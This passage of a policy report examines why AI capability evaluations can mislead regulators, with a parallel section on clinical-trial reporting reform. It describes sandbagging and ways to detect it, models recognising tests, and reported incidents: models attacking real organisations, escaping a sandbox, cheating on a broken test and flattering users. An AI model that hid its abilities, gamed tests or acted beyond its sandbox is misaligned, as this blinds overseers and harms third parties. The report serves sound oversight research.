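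An attacker has no answer key to show which of a model's attempts is correct. A hacker can find out by trying each one, because a break-in either works or fails and another attempt costs a few dollars. In a laboratory, finding out that a procedure was wrong may take weeks and use up scarce materials. The rise from 10% to 65% over ten attempts is therefore a realistic guide to hacking but can badly overstate how much a model helps an amateur biologist.

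The Forum also warns against assuming that attackers will overcome every limitation, since some attackers can do so only occasionally or in particular circumstances.

McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-budget scores are informative about attackers with few resources and high-budget scores about well-funded ones, which is a good argument for testing at several levels of effort. If a regulator has to start with one score, the high-budget one is safer. A developer that thinks it overstates the risk has a strong incentive to say so and produce evidence, whereas nobody may notice that a low-budget score was too low until an attacker tries harder than the testers did.

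## Sandbagging: models that underperform in tests

Better prompts, better tools and more computing time raise a model's score only if the model tries to do well. A sandbagging model deliberately scores lower than it could. Van der Weij and colleagues gave this definition and an early demonstration in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). They told leading models of the time to underperform, and the models did so on some tests but not others, according to Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026). A model that does badly at everything would not sell, but one that does badly only on weapons questions can look both capable and safe.

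### When the developer causes it

A dishonest developer could train its model to fail weapons tests and then report the low scores accurately, much as a carmaker can fit a defeat device that lowers a car's emissions during testing. Researchers have shown that this is possible by building such models. They usually train the model to show its full ability only when given a password, so if the score jumps when they supply it, they know the model had the ability all along. These experiments don't show that any company has trained a commercial model this way.

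A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, describes two ways this might happen. A company may try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge but only suppress it. Or it may train the model not to refuse dangerous requests, and the model may stop refusing openly but still give poor answers. In both cases the company would report, in good faith, a score that is too low. The second possibility is a problem for testers, who often rely on a version of the model trained not to refuse.

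### When nobody asked for it

The evidence that models sandbag unprompted is much thinner. Meinke and colleagues reported in 2024 that some models strategically underperformed without being told to, but in scenarios designed to see whether models would scheme. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that models can sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence that they had yet tried it spontaneously.

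Testers have caught ordinary models doing the opposite of sandbagging. AISI monitors its capability tests for cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a hacking test so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. This doesn't prove that no model ever sandbags, but it is what one would expect from systems whose training rewards high scores.

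### How well testers can catch it

Taylor and colleagues ran a contest to test whether investigators could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two scored at least 10 percentage points lower on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd behaviors, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators. The investigators, a blue team of similar size, then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

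The blue team first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by declaring them all honest.

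The red team tried hard to fool the investigators, so the contest's results apply better to a dishonest developer than to a model that learned to sandbag by accident. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team had only 40 hours, but its ordinary methods mostly worked, and it missed one sandbagging model. Ten models and a single blue team are also too few to estimate a detection rate that a regulator could use in Bayes' rule.

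If a model says it is sandbagging when asked, that confession is weak evidence unless the testers know how often that kind of model confesses falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested several ordinary models with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the red team had made its sandbaggers, falsely confessed on three questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Three other models answered every question correctly.

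*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a more elaborate way of asking, which is to train a small add-on that makes a model report what it has learned to do. With the add-on, AISI's two sandbaggers described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that had other bad habits but did not sandbag. The add-on never identified the specific behaviour, but it produced a signal on models where all ten methods in AISI's study had failed.

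A model's responses are still weak evidence of sandbagging. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. One response that describes sandbagging would raise this to about 19%, and one that doesn't would lower it to about 8%. More responses would help, but less than if they were independent, because they all come from the same model and may share the same error.

### Models that can tell they are in a test

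A model must be able to recognise tests to sandbag only in them. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has increased over the past year. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. AISI had tested a pre-release version and published the results in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This was an alignment evaluation, which tests a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. The model also may not have concluded that it was being evaluated in all of those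 runs.

Anthropic measured something narrower. It used tools that read the model's internal state to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found them in 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema (2026), who reports these figures in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size. The complaint seems fair, since the 43% could include both choices to act more cautiously and choices to point out that the scenario looks artificial.

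Anthropic did comment on the effect for an earlier and less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5. The system card reports that Sonnet 5 openly mentioned testing significantly more than previous models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

An informal experiment suggests that the effect can be larger in some newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task where they tend to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

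### What awareness means for a capability test

All of these figures come from tests of behaviour. If a model behaves well because it thinks somebody is watching, the test doesn't show how it behaves otherwise. Capability tests are different because most of them, such as a list of 300 multiple-choice questions about viruses, are obviously tests. Students also know when they are sitting an exam, and most try harder because of it.

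Believing it is being tested can also make a model try harder, or at least remove a reason to stop. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, and then went ahead with the attack. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so the belief that it was in a test can't fully explain its behaviour. Still, a regulator who assumed that a model would hide its hacking ability when it believed it was being tested would have been wrong here.

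The distinction makes a large difference to the earlier arithmetic. In that example, a negative result from a test with 90% sensitivity lowered the probability of a dangerous capability from 30% to 4%. Suppose now that a capable model has some chance of holding back, and that the test never detects the capability when it does:

| Chance that a capable model holds back | Sensitivity of the test | Probability after a negative result |
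|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 4% |
| 5% | 86% | 6% |
| 20% | 72% | 11% |
| 96% | 4% | 30% |

AISI's 96% figure describes the model's awareness, not the chance that it held back. The figure doesn't show whether that chance is high enough to make the test worthless or close to zero, so a regulator also needs evidence about the model's effort.

A developer could get such evidence by repeating peralice's comparison with a capability test. It would give the model the same tasks with and without signs that they were a test, and compare the scores. Equal scores would show that those particular signs made no difference. A lower score with the signs would need an explanation, though it might be an innocent one. For example, a model that cheated less when told about the test would score lower even though its ability hadn't changed.

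This comparison works only if the version without the signs is convincing, which is possible for some tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants sabotage safety research. They found that the models were close to chance at telling the test from real use. Those models included a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may be better at telling the difference. A coding task is also much easier to disguise as ordinary work than a question about making a pathogen.

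### Evidence that a model didn't hold back

Developers have begun to address sandbagging in their reports. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on potential sandbagging in tests for dangerous capabilities. Convincing evidence about whether a model is sandbagging would come from extra training, related tasks and the model's internals.

**Extra training.** In the AISI contest, one correct demonstration of how to answer a test question was enough to bring every sandbagging model back to full performance on that test. A developer can do the same and compare the scores before and after. If they hardly differ, the model probably wasn't holding back. If the score rises, the developer should report the higher score, whatever caused the difference. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as the best short-term remedy, but it has several limits:

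- The demonstration has to come from the same kind of test. Training on other tests didn't work, and neither did training the model not to refuse.
- Somebody has to supply a correct answer. The blue team used a stronger model for this, but the developer of the strongest model would need human experts, who may not know how to do the most dangerous tasks or want to write the answers down.
- A model with a password lock may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags because of goals it acquired in training.
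- The tests in the contest had clear right answers, so the method may work less well on long, open-ended tasks.

Regulators can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores on related tasks. If a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory procedures as well as an expert but scores like a beginner on the few that matter for weapons, the developer should explain the gap. A gap doesn't prove sandbagging, because filtered training data could also cause it. And if the model underperforms on all of biology, this comparison won't show a gap.

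The pattern of wrong answers can also be a sign of sandbagging. Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to catch patients who fake memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get 17 or fewer less than 5% of the time. A person who scores well below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. Cacioli tried this on small language models told to underperform, but their scores didn't fall below chance in this way. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) investigates this position preference by shuffling the options, but warns against relying on the result alone.

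A probe is a simple program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of something, such as deception. In the AISI contest, probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. The blue team struggled to decide how strong a signal should count as an alarm.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice and Kreer, 2024) proposed adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. As the noise increases, a model that isn't sandbagging gets steadily worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first, probably because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. Tice and Kreer called this improvement a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues tried a related technique after their contest, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.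 It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the blue team win.

More recent work tries to find where in a model the sandbagging happens, so that an auditor can intervene there and bring out the hidden ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that a bad actor could misuse this knowledge. That is a good reason for a developer to share some details of its checks with a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them.

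Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch a model of that time that tried to sandbag. That is less safe to assume now, because AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A developer's report that its probes found no sandbagging is another negative result, so the regulator has to ask how often those probes would catch a real case. So far, researchers have measured this mainly on models that they or their colleagues built to sandbag. The checks also give no reassurance that the developer didn't build in the sandbagging itself, because the developer runs them.

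### The case for blaming weak testing

Still, there is good evidence for the sceptical view that ordinary under-elicitation explains most low scores. AISI had found no spontaneous sandbagging by the end of 2025, and simple changes to a scaffold can double a model's score. In the AISI contest, extra training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a model's score would often rise after training even if the original test was merely weak.

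Existing methods may also be good enough for current models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a study that drew on 25 expert interviews, concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for now. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would presumably include the ability to underperform undetected. But the report's stated limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

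A competent sandbagger would look just like an under-elicited model, which weakens the sceptic's argument. Finding no sandbagging is only weak evidence of its absence when the methods used missed half the sandbaggers in the first round of a contest. The 2025 finding also concerned models that were less able to recognise tests than today's are. The sceptic is probably right about the low scores published so far, but a regulator shouldn't assume the same of each new model.

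For a single test, it may not matter whether a low score came from weak testing or deliberate failure, since extra training is a sensible response to both. The cause matters a great deal for the rest of the report. A poor prompt on a chemistry test is little reason to doubt the hacking results, but a model that deliberately failed one test may have deliberately failed others. A developer can try to tell the two causes apart by giving the model the same amount of training on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If weak testing was the cause, scores on both kinds of task should rise. If only the scores on dangerous tasks rise, and the developer can rule out refusals and filtered training data as the cause, the regulator has reason to doubt every other negative result in the report.

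## Differences between the tested model and the model in use

A developer may have tested a different system from the one that customers, thieves or its own staff use, even if it elicited the model's capabilities well, published every result and had good evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

The regulator has to check separately whether the tested configuration matches the one in use and whether the tasks represent real misuse. A multiple-choice virology test of the exact product on sale uses the right configuration, but it is poor evidence of whether a novice could grow a virus with the product's help. A laboratory trial of last year's model may have realistic tasks, but it doesn't test the model now in use.

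### How the configuration changes

If a model gains a better tool, or anything else that adds to what it can do, after it is tested, the earlier report understates the risk. A report overstates the risk when the testers had something that users lack, such as a version of the model that never refuses.

| Difference | Documented case | How the report misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Another version of the model | Meta's Llama 4 entry in Chatbot Arena differed from the version people could download | Either way |
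| Safeguards on in the test, missing or bypassed in use | Anthropic's filters would have stopped hacking runs in which its unfiltered models attacked real targets | Too reassuring |
| Safeguards off in the test, on in use | Anthropic ran an uplift trial with a version of Mythos Preview that doesn't refuse | Too alarming about the public service |
| Better tools or scaffold | A better scaffold raised MiMo-V2.6-Pro's hacking score from 32.4% to 67.0% | Too reassuring |
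| More computing time | With 20 times the tokens, the best models went from roughly 2-hour to 14-hour hacking tasks | Too reassuring |
| Further training | A retrained Claude Opus 4.8 carried out a simulated attack that no released model attempted | Usually too reassuring |
| An update after the report | OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o far more flattering | Either way |
| Internal use before release | Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it | No public report exists yet |

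A developer may train several versions of a model before choosing one to release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two versions of Mythos 5. Only the first was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around a restriction. The second did slightly worse on tests of its tendencies, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. A report on the first version would have described a somewhat better-behaved model than the one Anthropic released.

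Safeguards can hide an ability completely. Anthropic took the records of three hacking tests in which its models had attacked real organisations, and ran them through the filters from three of its released models. Every filter triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. If Anthropic had tested the models with these filters on, they would presumably have scored close to zero, despite being able to break into real systems.

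"Without safeguards" can also mean different things. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models in those hacking tests ran without filters and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they could still refuse. The uplift trial in the table used a "helpful-only" version, which developers build to comply with any request. A report needs to specify which kind of model the testers used.

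Retraining can change what a model is willing to do as well as what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack, with deliberately easy exploits, and none of the eight production models it reported on attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on training tasks attacked in 38% of runs. Someone who stole a model, or a customer allowed to train it, could make a similar change, and the developer's report on the original model wouldn't reveal it.

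### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic version of ChatGPT reached users. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory feature made the problem worse, so the software around the model also affected its behavior.

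OpenAI's usual evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update based on the positive results. Two days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI saw that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

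OpenAI tried the update itself on real customers, so a mismatch in configuration doesn't explain this failure. OpenAI measured whether those customers liked the answers, and people often like being flattered. So a developer can test the right model in the right product and still miss a problem that its tests don't measure.

Flattery is a tendency, not a capability, and OpenAI tests more extensively for known dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so this case doesn't show that its tests for those dangers miss as much. However, the case shows that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it admits that its release notes for this one contained too little detail about the changes.

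### A simulation connected to the internet

GPT-4o's test results looked fine, but problems appeared in real use. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that models in some of its tests had access to the real internet. These tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

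In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

An honest developer can be wrong about its own test conditions for months. The earliest incident happened in January, and neither company noticed anything until July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but the review missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

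Scores from such a test are hard to interpret. In two of the incidents, the models had trouble reaching the machine they were supposed to attack, so they looked elsewhere. If the scoring counted only captured flags, such a run would look like a lack of ability, even though the model had broken into a real company's systems.

The incidents don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic later rebuilt the exercise as a genuine simulation, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. But an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in real use. A regulator who reads the 82% as a forecast may therefore overestimate the risk.

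Cutting a test off from the internet makes it safer but less realistic, since many customers' agents can go online. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when it tested the model in July (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Whether or not a developer allows access, it should check whether the model could reach the internet during the test and report the result, rather than what it told the model.

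### Comparing tests with results

Researchers can check whether test scores predict real-world results by watching people use a model for the real task or something close to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this in a laboratory, where 153 novices attempted the core steps of producing a virus from genetic material: growing cells, copying and assembling DNA, and making the virus. Of the 77 who could use AI models, 4 completed all three steps (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

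o3 outperformed expert virologists on a written test. On this evidence, concluding from that result that such a model would turn novices into competent virologists would have overstated the risk.

The trial is weaker evidence that the models were no help. There were only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with it could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. AI may also have helped participants grow cells, since 51 of the 64 who stayed for the whole study in the AI group succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 in the other group. But this was one of several comparisons, and the difference wasn't statistically significant among all participants.

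The participants used models from mid-2025. Developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026, so even this realistic trial did not test the strongest models available. Large laboratory trials are slow, so regulators will usually have to apply their results to newer models.

Computer-based studies are quicker to run but further from the real task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much models help novices on eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a technical background did longer coding and agent tasks, typically one each. A study like this can show whether a model helps someone plan or write code, which a real attacker might well need, but not whether that person could then do the laboratory work.

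Usage data also allows a comparison between the tested model and the model in use, at least for tendencies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulates the use of a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave, then checks the forecasts against real conversations. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes, so they couldn't adjust the predictions to fit.

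For privacy and other reasons, the data leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, the coding agent Codex, software that connects to the models directly, and people who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. It could easily miss someone planning a serious crime. The method can therefore show whether a forecast holds for ordinary chats, but a regulator shouldn't extend that result to determined attackers or autonomous agents.

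Researchers can also keep the task the same and examine only the environment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) re-creates tasks from real use and compares the artificial transcripts with the real ones to see which look more realistic. A perfect re-creation would be judged more realistic about half the time. The paper's method consistently outperformed Petri, a public testing tool from Anthropic, but in some settings its transcripts were still rarely judged more realistic than the real ones. Even when the task comes from real use, the environment can reveal that it is a test, which matters if models behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

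A period of public use without a major incident is also evidence about a model's risk. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that catastrophic risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable, but it depends on somebody noticing incidents. When METR wrote this in March, nobody knew that an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during the January test. That happened in a test and not in public use, so METR's statement was correct, but a regulator should ask how hard anyone has looked for incidents.

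### When a change calls for a new report

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds up. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company itself said would undermine its case has come true.
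- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests or greatly improve testing methods.

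If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before the change goes on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model they have already assessed.

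The triggers cover most of the gaps in the table above. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that the company decides what counts as a material change, which weakens them. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle. A company that expected the same of an update today could conclude in good faith that it didn't need a new report.

### Models that only the company uses

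The developer's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives these dates and adds that internal models may have fewer safeguards than public ones and may have access to the company's code and training systems. The eventual public report may therefore describe a more restricted system than the one the company has been using.

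Internal models also change continuously, without the release dates that prompt a new report. Kwon and Casper find that neither California nor New York defines which changes require developers to provide new information between the regular summaries of internal risk. The EU requires a full Model Report only when a model goes on the market.

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report on any internal system that poses a higher risk than anything they have released. The risk might be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or has undergone a new kind of training that makes its goals harder to check. If the system undermines the developer's existing argument for safety, the developer should give the regulator a new one within 14 days. A report every three months would catch small changes that add up. Developers would have to include the strongest arguments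 against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out.

Charnock and colleagues want benchmark scores for each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also want developers to disclose how internal models differ from public ones, what share of the company's internal computing the internal models use, and how long those models work without human direction. A regulator could use those answers to judge whether the test conditions resembled the way staff use the model. Because some of this information would interest competitors, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving regulators the sensitive details in confidence.

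Under either proposal, the developer would still assess itself. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A regulator with only the company's summary would have had much less evidence for that doubt.

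## What drug trial reporting reforms achieved

Like AI developers, drug companies test their own products and earn more if the results look good. For decades, they also largely chose which clinical trial results doctors could read. Medical journals and governments have been trying to change this since the early 2000s, and researchers have measured their progress.

### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

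In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared accounts of the same antidepressant trials in medical journals and in the reviews that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes when a company applies to sell a drug. The comparison covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critique of the research on these drugs.

The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly did better than a placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review covering around 50 treatments, reports that companies published 37 of these. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that made the drug look effective, and only three were published in a way that let readers recognise the results as disappointing.

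A doctor who read all 51 published trials would therefore have found 48 of them (94%) favourable. The FDA judged 51% of the 74 trials positive. The drugs beat placebo on average even in the FDA's figures, but the published trials overstated the benefit by 32%. Of the 48 trials that looked positive in print, the FDA judged 37 (about 77%) positive.

A published article can make a negative trial look positive. Every trial is supposed to have a primary outcome, the one measure by which it succeeds or fails, and most also have several secondary outcomes. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* looked at 105 antidepressant trials, including Turner's 74, and classified some of them slightly differently than Turner had. For ten negative trials, the published article left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. Nobody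 could have discovered this without the FDA's reviews. Another five articles reported the poor result but still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked.

Switching outcomes works for the same reason as picking one test setup out of five. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The company can then write its article about that outcome.

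### What the FDA had that doctors didn't

None of this misled the FDA, because it didn't rely on the journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that the agency receives a trial's protocol before the trial starts. The protocol sets out what the trial will measure and how the company will analyse it, so the company can't later hide the trial or change its primary outcome without the FDA noticing.

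A company that applies for approval also has to submit information on all its trials of the drug, including those that failed. The FDA generally gets the data on individual patients, so its statisticians can redo the company's analysis. Its inspectors can visit a hospital that took part in a trial and compare the company's figures with the patients' records.

The antidepressant vilazodone shows why readers need to know how many trials were run. The FDA reviewed seven trials of it, two positive and five negative, and approved it in 2011. The company published only the two positive ones. If the drug had no effect, and each trial had a 2.5% chance of favouring it by luck, two successes in two trials would happen about once in 1,600 times, while at least two successes in seven would happen about once in 80. A doctor who knew of only two trials would then have thought the evidence roughly 20 times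 stronger than it was. The omission is partly excusable because three of the five failed trials tested only doses of 20 mg or less, while both successful ones used 40 mg. The FDA could take the doses into account, but journal readers couldn't because no articles on the failed trials had been published.

Even people who request the FDA's files may not get all the trial data. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers used the Freedom of Information Act to request the agency's reviews of six antidepressants. The reviews they received left out the average improvement in nine well-controlled trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the missing data for four of these trials on a drug company's website.

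### Registering trials in advance

In 2004 a group of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish a trial only if it had been registered in advance. A registry entry describes the trial and its planned outcomes, so anyone can see that the trial exists and check the published article against the plan. The United States had launched a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. Turner and colleagues report that the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

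*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) appears to provide dramatic evidence that registration changes results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

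Researchers had registered the later trials before publication, but not the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin think this is the likeliest explanation they examined for the drop in positive results, because researchers who have declared a primary outcome can't replace it with one that gave a better result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have looked positive, almost exactly the old rate.

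They also tested some rival explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare the new drug with an effective treatment instead of a placebo. Industry helped fund 23 of the 25, which should have made favorable results more likely. Large trials at this institute nearly always get published, so the change probably doesn't come from unpublished trials.

Still, this before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration was the cause. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the data equally well. Fewer promising heart drugs were reaching trials by then, and better ordinary care may have left less for a new drug to add. Thirteen of the 25 later trials were published before 2005, so the editors' rule can't have been responsible for those. Eighteen had started before ClinicalTrials.gov existed, and Kaplan and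 Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was registered at any time before publication, so some researchers may have known a good deal about how their trial was going when they declared its purpose.

Many researchers also ignored the rule. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that only 64% of 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 were registered in advance. Turner and colleagues add that many journals that officially support the rule still publish trials registered late or not at all.

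### The law on posting results

A registry of plans shows that a trial took place but not what it found. In 2007 Congress therefore passed a law requiring companies and researchers to register certain trials and post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that these requirements do not cover most of the registry's more than 500,000 studies, including the small early trials known as phase 1.

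*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first full check of whether people were obeying the new regulations. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had reported within the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. DeVito and colleagues called compliance "poor, and not improving", and blamed a probable lack of enforcement.

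According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail to* (2020), universities, hospitals and governments were far more likely than companies to break the reporting rules, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to have their results reported on time. In France, 69% of private trials completed in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% of public ones, according to the medical journal Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Academics have little to gain from hiding a failed trial, but they also get little credit for writing one up. A missing result is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than the antidepressant case might suggest.

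In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. On March 30 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results* points out that the agency didn't say which period the estimate covered. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, says in its post *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that an independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 36% in DeVito's study, so compliance has probably improved, although the three counts don't use the same method.

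Results also arrive late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) examines trials linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. The average delay between a randomised trial's completion and its posted results rose from 841 days for 2016 to 1,226 days for 2020, and stayed above a year throughout the period. These averages exclude trials that never posted results.

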